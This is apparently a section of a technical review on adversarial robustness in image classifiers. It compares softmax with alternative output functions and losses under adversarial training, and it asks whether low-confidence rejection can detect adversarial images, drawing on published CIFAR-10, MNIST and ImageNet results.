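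For each batch, the inner search is usually about ten steps of PGD on the attack loss $L_A$. The training algorithm then takes one step to reduce the training loss $L_T$. The Mądry group used cross-entropy for both losses, so softmax affects the direction of the attack in the inner problem and how much each perturbed image changes the weights in the outer problem.

The two losses can differ. A common variant called TRADES trains on the cross-entropy of the clean image plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the predictions for the clean and perturbed images. The KL divergence between probability vectors $p$ and $q$ is $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when they are equal. If $p$ gives all its probability to the correct class, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy of $q$.

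A new output function could therefore help by producing training images that are more likely to fool the network, or by making the network learn more from the same images. It could also do harm that isn't possible in ordinary training. If $L_A$ leads away from the decision boundary, the network trains on images whose perturbations don't push it toward a mistake.

### Hypersphere embedding

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, keep softmax but restrict what goes into it. They scale the features $h$ and each class's weight vector $w_k$ to length 1 and drop the biases, so the logit of class $k$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta_k$ between them. The training loss is cross-entropy on

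$$s\,(\cos\theta_k - m\,y_k)$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The scale $s$ is 15, and the margin $m = 0.2$ forces the correct class to win by a larger angle.

The argument for normalising features starts with the inner problem of adversarial training, which is to find the perturbation that most increases the loss. Without biases, lengthening the feature vector $h$ multiplies all the logits by the same factor and cannot change the prediction, yet an ordinary attack uses part of its perturbation to change that length. When Pang and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with two steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 50.37% with the usual loss and to 33.75% with a loss that used normalised features. softRmax has the opposite effect to normalisation, since an attack can increase its loss by moving the logits outward.

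They then trained Wide ResNets with and without the embedding and attacked them at a budget of 0.031. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Attack | Adversarial training | With the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.97 | 59.36 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.63 | 57.59 |
| PGD on the network's training loss, 20 steps | 53.97 | 55.25 |
| PGD on the network's training loss, 500 steps | 51.63 | 52.54 |
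| FAB | 51.23 | 54.45 |

The gain of more than five points in the first row falls to 1.3 when the attack uses the training loss. The scale $s$ probably explains this, because the first two attacks left it out. Suppose the correct class has a cosine of 0.8, one wrong class has 0.4 and the other eight have 0. Without the scale, the class at 0.4 gets 16% of the probability that softmax gives to wrong classes, so the attack pushes towards all nine at once. With $s = 15$ it gets 98%, so the attack pushes almost entirely towards that class.

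Their ablation fits this explanation. Under the 20-step attack without the scale, normalising only the features gave 54.46% and normalising only the weights gave 53.93%, both close to the baseline. Normalising both, which is the only way of the three to confine the logits to between $-1$ and 1, gave 58.95%. Gains were also less than one point under two black-box attacks that estimate gradients from the model's scores, at their longest settings. On ImageNet the embedding gained between 6.0 and 8.5 points, but only under PGD.

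Under AutoAttack, a Wide ResNet with the embedding had 53.16% accuracy, and a wider one had 53.74%. Pang and colleagues give no AutoAttack figure for a matching network without the embedding. Two other networks with the wider architecture but different training recipes had 53.42% and 54.39% accuracy, so any advantage from the embedding is likely to be small.

### Squared error instead of KL divergence

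Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, change the loss but not the output layer. They argue that ordinary adversarial training pushes the network to give the same probabilities everywhere within the perturbation budget, even where the true class probabilities change, which makes the network too smooth. They instead train its predictions to follow the true probabilities at each point. Since these are unknown for real images, they derive bounds that can be used in their place. The bounds require a distance metric between probability vectors, or an increasing convex function of one, so they work with squared error but not with KL divergence.

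This isn't the squared error that Hu and colleagues used, which compares the network's raw outputs with targets. Here softmax remains, and the loss is $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$. The main difference from cross-entropy is in how it treats bad mistakes. With two classes, where $p$ is the probability of the correct one, the slopes of the two losses with respect to the logit margin have these sizes:

$$\text{cross-entropy: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{squared error: } 4p(1-p)^2$$

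Cross-entropy and squared error have equal slopes at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.01$, the slope is 0.99 for cross-entropy but only 0.04 for squared error, so under squared error a perturbed image that the network gets badly wrong has little influence on the weights.

The first comparison used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with five training runs for each setting and a separately chosen learning rate for each loss. Accuracies are in per cent, with AutoAttack at 8/255:

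| Training method | KL: clean | KL: AutoAttack | Squared error: clean | Squared error: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.46 | 48.39 | 82.13 | 49.41 |
| TRADES | 81.47 | 49.14 | 83.50 | 49.44 |

Capping the loss on each image raised the two squared-error figures to 49.63% and 49.57%. The gain is several times the variation between runs for PGD training, but about equal to it for TRADES. In a separate test with ten steps of PGD, squared error led by 1.6 points with each loss at its best learning rate. AutoAttack thus removes much less of this gain than it did with Hu and colleagues' networks.

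Larger networks gained less. With a million extra training images from a generative model, switching to squared error changed a large Wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.58% to 63.74% with $\beta = 4$, and to 63.35% with $\beta = 3$. Its clean accuracy rose from 86.94% to 88.57% with $\beta = 4$ and 89.01% with $\beta = 3$. On CIFAR-100, the same switch with $\beta = 3$ added five points of clean accuracy and lost 0.4 points of robust accuracy. The baselines had trained for twice as many epochs, so the comparison may understate the benefit of squared error. But some of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the choice of $\beta$. On a smaller Wide ResNet, squared error gave 86.64% clean accuracy with $\beta = 6$ and 88.60% with $\beta = 3$, at almost the same robust accuracy.

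### Taking softmax out of the training losses

*Adversarial Training without Hard Labels* (Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity, 2024) compares two versions of one method that differ in whether they use softmax in training. The teacher is an ordinary network trained only on clean images. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and to give the same output for both. One version measures the mismatch as KL divergence between softmax outputs. The other uses the mean squared error between logits in both the training loss and the attack loss, so the attack used during training moves the logits as far as it can from their clean values.

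They tested five values of $\beta$, here the weight on matching the teacher, with ResNet-18 and AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 the logit version had higher robust accuracy at every value, by 1.0 to 1.7 points, and its clean accuracy was also higher. On CIFAR-100 the results were mixed, with the logit version between 1.9 points worse and 1.2 points better. The best robust accuracy there was 25.09% with softmax and 24.20% with logits, though the logit version's clean accuracy was more than four points higher at those settings.

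The experiment changes both the distance measure and the output function, so the gain may not come from dropping softmax. The same $\beta$ may also set a different balance in the two versions. Still, this is the closest experiment here to a direct test of softmax inside the min-max problem, and the effect is about one point on the easier data set.

### Softmax temperature

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) divide the logits by a temperature $\tau$ during training but not during testing. Defensive distillation does the same and also trains on soft labels.

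In ordinary training, raising the temperature $\tau$ appears to improve robustness greatly. Under 20 steps of PGD, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 had 0% accuracy when trained with $\tau = 1$, 0.56% with $\tau = 10$ and 91.09% with $\tau = 30$. Xuan and colleagues argue that testing at $\tau = 1$ leaves the attack's gradients intact. But training has already enlarged the logits, as in defensive distillation. If the correct logit leads by 5 after division by 30, it leads by 150 without the division, which exceeds the single-precision limit of about 103. With $\tau = 10$ it would lead by only 50, and PGD would still work. The jump in accuracy between $\tau = 10$ and $\tau = 30$ is therefore consistent with saturation.

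Xuan and colleagues explain the result differently. They argue that high temperatures place an image's features at almost equal distances from all the wrong classes, so an untargeted attack has no clear direction and only a small gradient. They acknowledge that the protection fails against targeted attacks, in which they include attacks on the DLR loss. Their Carlini-Wagner attack left 43.35% accuracy at $\tau = 30$, but it overestimated accuracy at $\tau = 1$, leaving 19.19% where PGD had left zero.

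Their test with adversarial training is more relevant here. The loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(z(x)/\tau,\, y) + \mathrm{CE}(z(x^*),\, y)$$

so the temperature applies only to the clean image. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 42.63% with $\tau = 1$ and 49.16% with $\tau = 70$, and clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. They ran no AutoAttack test on these networks.

Even if the gain is real, the softer probabilities may explain little of it. Dividing the logits by 70 also divides the gradient of the clean term by 70. The network cannot compensate by enlarging its logits, because the second term has no temperature and keeps them at their normal size. Training is then close to the Mądry group's original method, which uses only perturbed images. Training a network with the clean term multiplied by $1/70$ and no temperature would show whether the gain comes from the softer probabilities or the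 weaker clean term. The baseline is also weak, since the smaller ResNet-18 that Al-Najjar and colleagues trained by the original method kept 47.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test.

### Temperature in a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A second way to make a network robust is to limit its Lipschitz constant $L$. The lower bound on the input margin derived earlier, $M/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ for a logit margin $M$, then becomes a certified radius within which no attack can succeed. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the classes in real image data sets are well separated. They proved that a locally Lipschitz function could therefore be both accurate and robust on these data sets, and they blamed current training methods for the accuracy that robust networks usually lose.

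The loss matters more when $L$ is fixed than it does in an ordinary network. Training can cancel the effect of a temperature in an ordinary network by enlarging the weights. Fixing $L$ prevents this, so the loss determines which images get the limited margin available.

In an example with six points on a line, the positive class has two points at 2 and one at $-1$, and the negative class has three at $-2$. The difference between the two logits may change by at most 1 per unit of distance. At a very low temperature, almost all of the loss comes from the points with the smallest margins, so training puts the boundary at $-1.5$, halfway between the closest opposing points. This boundary classifies all six points correctly, but only the two at 2 have a certified radius of 1 or more.

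At a very high temperature, the loss is almost a straight line over the range of possible margins, so a gain for a distant point counts as much as a gain for a close one. The boundary moves to $-0.5$, the mean of the six points. This misclassifies the point at $-1$, while the other five have a radius of at least 1.5. Clean accuracy falls from 100% to 83%, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rises from 33% to 83%.

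Losses that require a fixed logit margin involve the same tradeoff. All six points can meet a margin of 0.5, but they can't all meet a margin of 3. With a margin of 3, the total shortfall is smallest when the boundary is anywhere from $-1$ to 1, which puts the positive point at $-1$ on the boundary or on the wrong side. For softRmax, the distance between the targets would act as the required margin. Its targets are unit vectors $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and a tightly constrained network might be unable to separate two similar images by that much, so the scale of the targets would need tuning like a temperature.

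### Prototype classifiers

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) combines a Lipschitz penalty with a distance-based output layer. The layer, generalised learning vector quantisation (GLVQ), stores one prototype image per class and passes it through the same network as the input. It predicts the class whose prototype has features closest to the input's.

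Let $d^+$ be the distance from an image's features to the prototype of the correct class, and $d^-$ the distance to the nearest wrong one. Moving the features by $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the prediction cannot change until $r$ reaches $\frac{1}{2}(d^- - d^+)$. If the earlier layers stretch distances by at most $L$, the guaranteed input margin is

$$\frac{d^- - d^+}{2L}$$

With distances of 3 and 1 and $L = 0.5$, no change shorter than 2 can alter the prediction. If $L$ is 10, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than 0.1.

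To keep $L$ low, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training image and penalise the network when the features move by more than 0.032 times the length of the noise. This takes one extra forward pass per batch, far less computation than the inner attack of adversarial training. They train the network with an ordinary linear last layer, then freeze the network and fit a linear support vector machine (SVM) and GLVQ on the same features as alternatives to that layer.

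On MNIST, the GLVQ network with the Lipschitz penalty kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.2, while every network without the penalty fell to nearly zero. Its clean accuracy was 98.09%. Adding the penalty raised the average change needed for a Carlini-Wagner attack from 1.57 to 2.93 with GLVQ and from 0.91 to 1.79 with the linear layer. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to the GLVQ network left the average change at 0.194 and lowered clean accuracy from 79.18% to 76.49%.

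Khan and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't apply to these networks. Random noise rarely falls along the direction in which a network stretches most, and even on the noisy training images the network exceeded the limit in 25% of cases on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. A penalty ten times as strong cut the CIFAR-10 figure to 40% but reduced clean accuracy from 75.54% to 67.00%. The networks' robustness figures therefore depend on the attacks used, which had a single random start and did not include AutoAttack.

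Khan and colleagues conclude that the choice of last layer mattered more than the Lipschitz penalty, because GLVQ generally did better than the linear layer and the SVM on identical features. This is the strongest claim for the output layer in any of these studies, but there is a reason to doubt it. They attacked the linear layers through cross-entropy and GLVQ through its own loss. In its usual form, that loss is an increasing function of

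$$\frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

and so of the ratio $d^+/d^-$. The two-class softRmax loss also depends only on such a ratio. An attack can raise it by moving the features away from both prototypes, so GLVQ may divert attacks in the same way as softRmax. With one prototype per class, GLVQ's boundaries are also flat hyperplanes, which either linear layer could have reproduced. An attack that minimises the distance to each wrong prototype in turn would test whether the advantage is real.

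Khan and colleagues warn against a related mistake that they made in early experiments. They included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack maximised, which made the networks look much more robust than they were.

### How the gains compare

All the figures in this table are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent. The first and fifth rows come from Al-Najjar and colleagues, the rest from the 2022 paper by Pang and colleagues, which compares their networks with earlier ones:

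| Change | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 0 | 47.17 |
| No generated images to 1 million | Large Wide ResNet | 57.14 | 63.58 |
| 1 million generated images to 100 million | Large Wide ResNet | 63.58 | 66.10 |
| Smaller to larger network | Wide ResNets, 1 million images | 60.73 | 63.58 |
| Softmax outputs to logits in the losses ($\beta = 0.2$) | ResNet-18 | 49.46 | 50.56 |
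| KL divergence to squared error (PGD training) | ResNet-18 | 48.39 | 49.41 |
| KL divergence to squared error (TRADES, $\beta = 4$) | Large Wide ResNet | 63.58 | 63.74 |

The rows for extra data compare networks from different papers, so other parts of the training setup also differed. Even so, extra data and larger networks each improved robustness more than any change to the output layer or its loss. The robust networks in the table date from 2020 to 2024, and later ones may do better.

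Extra data seems to improve robustness only when the network is trained adversarially on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models and found that ordinary training on a larger data set made Transformers less robust, though it improved most of the other qualities measured. Adversarial training increased robustness but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images.

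Size and architecture also matter on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports AutoAttack results at 4/255 for four adversarially trained models on a sample of 1,000 images. ResNet-101, with 45 million parameters, had 42.2% accuracy under attack. The Transformer ViT-B, with 87 million, had 49.7%. The convolutional ConvNeXt-L and the Transformer Swin-L, with almost 200 million each, had 60.1% and 62.3%. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule, so size doesn't account for the whole range.

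All four produce their class probabilities with softmax. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench when Reznik and colleagues consulted it in February 2025. This shows that models with softmax can exceed 60% robust accuracy on ImageNet. It does not show that softmax is the best choice, because a model's rank also depends on its size, data and training.

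### Would softRmax add anything to adversarial training?

Wang and Loog proposed combining softRmax with adversarial training, but neither they nor Ingendaa tested the combination. Near the correct target, the softRmax loss behaves like squared error, so it rises equally in every direction. This suggests that, in the min-max problem, the inner attack would find the change to the image that moves the logits farthest, whether or not they move towards another class, and the outer step would train the network to reduce that movement. The training would in effect penalise the local Lipschitz constant around each training image.

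The logit version tested by Al-Najjar and colleagues works much like softRmax, since its attack also moves the logits as far as possible in any direction. Its results, a gain of about one point on CIFAR-10 and mixed results on CIFAR-100, are therefore a reasonable first guess for softRmax. SoftRmax's heavy tail could make the results worse, because logits already past their target would move outward and give the network harmless images to train on. Using the DLR loss for the inner attack and softRmax only for the training loss would avoid this. If a softmax network trained on the same kind of attack scored as well as the softRmax network under AutoAttack, the heavy tail would have added nothing.

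## Do heavy-tailed outputs give adversarial inputs away by low confidence?

Heavy-tailed outputs reveal an adversarial input by low confidence only if its logits end up far from every class target, so they fail if the attacker moves the logits onto the target of a wrong class. Wang and Loog found that softRmax has near-chance confidence on the MNIST digits that FGSM makes it misclassify, but FGSM doesn't aim for high confidence. Attacks that do aim for it have defeated detectors based on softmax confidence, and attacks that imitate the logits of clean images have defeated detectors based on logits.

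### Rejecting inputs with low confidence

A classifier with a reject option answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the image to a person or another system. An output function that does not move the decision boundary could still help such a classifier if it gave adversarial images lower confidence than clean ones.

Two measures of how well confidence separates adversarial images from clean ones are common. The false-positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the classifier accepts when the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of clean images. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen clean image has higher confidence than a randomly chosen adversarial one. If two clean images have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and two adversarial images have 0.95 and 0.7, the clean image has the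 higher confidence in two of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the adversarial images usually have the higher confidence.

Softmax confidence is often worse than guessing at identifying adversarial inputs. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that its AUROC under PGD was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, which increases the probability the model gives to the wrong class.

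A detector could instead reject inputs with unusually high confidence, but this would work only against some attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, PGD tends to produce abnormally confident examples, while the Carlini-Wagner attack tends to produce examples abnormally close to the decision boundary. An adaptive attacker can also match the confidence of clean images.

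### Why softmax becomes certain far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if we multiply almost any input $x$ by a large enough number $c$, the confidence of a ReLU network with a softmax output on $cx$ comes as close to 1 as we like.

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. As $c$ grows, $cx$ moves outward along a straight line. The line can't leave a region and come back, because a convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points. With finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them forever. From there on, the logits are

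$$z(cx) = c\,Vx + a$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ belong to that last region. Each logit now grows or shrinks at a constant rate. If no two rows of $V$ are identical, then for almost every $x$ one logit has the highest rate, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to $c$. Softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a probability that tends to 1. Dividing the logits by a temperature only means that $c$ has to be larger.

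An output function that tends to $1/K$ escapes this result even though the network is the same. The rows of $V$ differ, so $Vx$ is zero only for exceptional inputs, and otherwise the length of $z$ grows in proportion to $c$. The same growth that makes softmax certain takes softRmax back to guessing. Suppose the logits of two classes are $0.3c$ and $0.1c$:

| $c$ | Logits | softmax | softRmax |
|---|---|---|---|
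| 10 | (3, 1) | 0.881 | 0.643 |
| 100 | (30, 10) | 0.999999998 | 0.510 |
| 1,000 | (300, 100) | 1.000 | 0.501 |

Hein and colleagues also proved a stronger guarantee for radial basis function networks, which compute each class score from Gaussian functions of the distances to the training points. The confidence of these networks is close to $1/K$ at every point far enough from all training data. A ReLU network with softRmax has no distance beyond which this is guaranteed, because large changes to an image in some directions hardly change the logits.

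Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a limited range and an attacker can't scale an image forever. To test how much this limit matters, they scaled up random noise until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When they brought the scaled pixels back into the valid range, the networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the noise images.

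### The size of the logits

Softmax also hides information that could help a detector. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) altered a photograph of an arctic fox until a ResNet-50 classified it as a radio with a confidence of 1, then continued the attack. The logit for "radio" rose to about 100, then 500, then 4,000, while the confidence stayed at 1. The attack would have been obvious from the logits, because the highest logit for any genuine image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23.

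A strong adversarial example can also be made to look weak when judged by its softmax confidence. Raising the logits of two wrong classes together kept that confidence at around 0.6, even as the images became better at fooling a second network.

softRmax does respond to the size of the logits. With a thousand classes, one logit at 4,000 and the rest at 0, its confidence is about 0.1%, which is chance level. But the same is true of a genuine image with one logit at 52, so the comparison makes sense only for a network trained with softRmax, whose clean images have logits near their targets.

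A simple limit on the logits catches the same images without a new output function. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, computed a limit for each class from the spread of its logits on the training images, and could set it so that no genuine image exceeded it. They concede that an attacker who knows about the limit can easily stay below it.

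Adversarial inputs can produce a smaller maximum logit than clean inputs do. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) found that the largest logit on MNIST averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits, 10.8 after BIM, 8.8 after FGSM and 3.4 after DeepFool. Their explanation is that an attack can raise a class's probability more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising that class's own.

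They trained a small network to predict from the logits whether a classification was correct. These are the AUROC values on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Inputs | Softmax confidence | Network on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 14.4 | 97.9 |
| FGSM | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| DeepFool | 95.0 | 89.0 |
| Ordinary errors | 67.6 | 69.8 |

DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where softmax confidence is already low. Its adversarial images had an average confidence of 54.0%, against 94.8% for correctly classified images. The large gain under BIM shows that the logits contain a signal that softmax discards. But Aigrain and Detyniecki trained the detector on examples of all three attacks, which they call one of its main drawbacks, and they tested no attack designed to evade it.

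### softRmax on attacked digits

Wang and Loog attacked their MNIST networks with FGSM at several budgets and plotted each network's confidence on the digits it got wrong. The softmax network was, on average, confident in its wrong answers. At $\varepsilon = 100$ it misclassified every digit with a confidence of 1, while the softRmax network's confidence was around 0.1, the level of a random guess.

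The result at $\varepsilon = 100$ concerns unfamiliar inputs more than adversarial ones. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, or over about three units if standardised, and the FGSM formula in the paper doesn't clip the perturbed values to the valid range. Adding or subtracting 100 at every pixel leaves a pattern of signs with almost no trace of the digit. Such an input is very far from the data, so softmax confidence should be near 1, by the theorem of Hein and colleagues, while the confidence of a heavy-tailed output should be near chance.

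At smaller budgets the low confidence is more relevant, but the attack may have caused it. FGSM perturbs the input to increase the softRmax loss, which can rise as the logits move away from all the targets. When all ten classes are equally likely, the loss is $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$. At the target of a wrong class the loss is infinite, because the wrong class has probability 1 there and the correct class has probability 0. A perfect attack on this loss would therefore produce a confident mistake wherever the budget allowed one, so near-chance confidence means that FGSM stopped far short of the worst input.

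Wang and Loog show the confidence on misclassified digits but give no AUROC or false-positive rate, so we can't tell how many clean digits a detector's confidence threshold would reject along with the attacked ones.

### Unfamiliar images

Antonello and Garner report these measures for t-softmax, but only on unfamiliar images. They trained classifiers on one data set, showed them images from another, and used the highest class probability to tell the two sets of images apart.

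With classifiers for clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST), t-softmax mostly did better than softmax. When the character classifier was shown pictures of clothing, though, only the version with $\nu = 5$ did better, and only slightly. On the clothing classifier, a rival method called ODIN did better overall than t-softmax but took about six times as long per image. ODIN changes each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, then measures that confidence using softmax with a temperature.

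The results were weaker for a larger network trained on CIFAR-10. t-softmax was much better than softmax at detecting Gaussian noise but worse at detecting photographs of scenes from LSUN. The heavy tail helped most with inputs that look nothing like the training data. An adversarial image looks almost exactly like the training data, so these results give little reason to expect t-softmax to detect one.

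Hein and colleagues tested this step from unfamiliar to adversarial inputs directly, though without a heavy-tailed function. They kept softmax and trained a network to give all classes equal probability on noise images and on everything within 0.3 of them per pixel. They call this adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). It pursues the same aim as a heavy tail by other means. These are the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

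| Inputs | Ordinary: mean confidence | Ordinary: AUROC | ACET: mean confidence | ACET: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test images | 0.949 | | 0.948 | |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.263 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.764 | 0.852 |
| Noise, altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial images | 1.000 | 0.034 | 0.633 | 0.512 |

ACET almost completely solved the problem for noise, even when an attacker altered the noise. It made no difference for CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble those in CIFAR-10. On adversarial images, it raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC from far below chance to chance level, but the classifier still accepted 59% of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of clean images. The AUROC on adversarial images was higher for the classifiers trained on MNIST (0.692) and SVHN (0.778), but only 0.267 for the one trained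 on CIFAR-100.

So a model that has low confidence far from the data can also have slightly lower confidence on adversarial images. Hein and colleagues call this improvement somewhat unexpected, because adversarial images lie close to the originals. The attack's perturbation budget was also large, at 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 26/255. A smaller change leaves the image closer to the data, where neither ACET nor a heavy tail is meant to lower confidence.

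### An attacker who aims for high confidence

With softRmax, the wrong class $j$ has a confidence of 1 at $z = e_j$. The attack proposed earlier minimises the distance from the logits to $e_j$, which also tends to raise the confidence, so the attacker needs no separate objective for evading the detector. HarMax has a similar point for each class, at the learned vector $w_j$.

Rejection does make the attacker's task harder. Take ten classes and suppose an attack moves the logits in a straight line from the correct target to a wrong one. For softmax, let the targets be ten times as long, since training with softmax produces larger logits. The confidence in the wrong class is then:

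| Share of the way | softmax | softRmax |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the boundary) | 0.487 | 0.214 |
| 70% | 0.975 | 0.477 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

To reach a confidence of 0.9, an attacker has to move the logits about 1.2 times as far as the decision boundary under softmax and 1.8 times as far under softRmax. If the logits moved in proportion to the pixels, the change to the image would have to grow by the same factors. This gives softRmax a real but small advantage. Hu and colleagues' networks, which had no adversarial training, misclassified more than 94% of test images after changes of at most 2/255, and 1.8 times that is 3.6/255, less than half the usual limit on the attacker's changes.

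Attacks of this kind have defeated detection by softmax confidence. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) tested two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The ordinary version stops once the wrong class has the highest logit, while the high-confidence version continues until that logit leads by 10, which gives a confidence above 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of softmax confidence was 99.5% against the ordinary version and 0.0% against the high-confidence version.

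They also tried to improve detection by changing the training loss. Their reverse cross-entropy trains the network to give all the wrong classes equal probability, which should leave an adversarial image with low confidence if it stays close to the boundary. The new loss raised the AUROC slightly, to 99.6%, for ordinary attacks, but it did almost nothing against an attacker who wanted high confidence, where the AUROC was 0.2%.

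Detection worked better when Pang and colleagues scored each image by how densely the training images of its predicted class surround it in the last hidden layer. With the new training loss, this score had an AUROC of 91.8% against the high-confidence attack. They then ran an attack designed to fool the density score too, and 88% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images scored at least as high as the median training image. This attack needed an average change of 3.89 levels out of 255 per pixel (root mean square), which is still small but about three times the 1.26 needed against a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

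*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a score that measures how stable a prediction remains under small changes to the image. The score had an AUROC of 0.80 against PGD at 4/255. When the attack also rewarded stability, the AUROC fell to 0.09 because the attacked images became more stable than the clean ones. The attack succeeded less often as it put more weight on stability, so the detector still hindered it. The paper does not claim adversarial robustness.

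### Copying the logits of a real image

An attacker can defeat every output function at once by making the logits of the altered image look like those of a clean image from another class. Softmax, softRmax and any other function of the logits would then give the altered image the same confidence as the clean one.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, used this idea against a detector based on how logits shift when noise is added to an image. The detector's inventors reported that it caught 99% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. Under the new attack it caught less than 2.2%, even when allowed to wrongly flag 5% of clean images. Hosseini and colleagues then trained a detector on the logits of their own adversarial images, but a further attack evaded it, and repeating the process didn't produce a robust detector. They conclude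 that statistics of the logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples.

Openmax had already failed in much the same way when Rozsa and colleagues altered images so that their logits approached the average logits of a wrong class.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* suggests that logit matching would probably fail on an adversarially trained network, citing earlier evidence that the logits of such a network are hard to match to those of another class. Low confidence could then be a useful warning, because an attacker might cross the boundary but not get close to $e_j$. But adversarial training would limit the attacker in the same way under softmax, so a test would have to compare the two functions on networks with the same training, using an attack that aims for high confidence. Wang and Loog's targeted attack on MNIST tried to raise the probability of a chosen wrong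 class, but they report only accuracy, not confidence. Antonello and Garner tested no adversarial inputs, and it is unclear whether anyone has since measured the confidence of a heavy-tailed output under such an attack.
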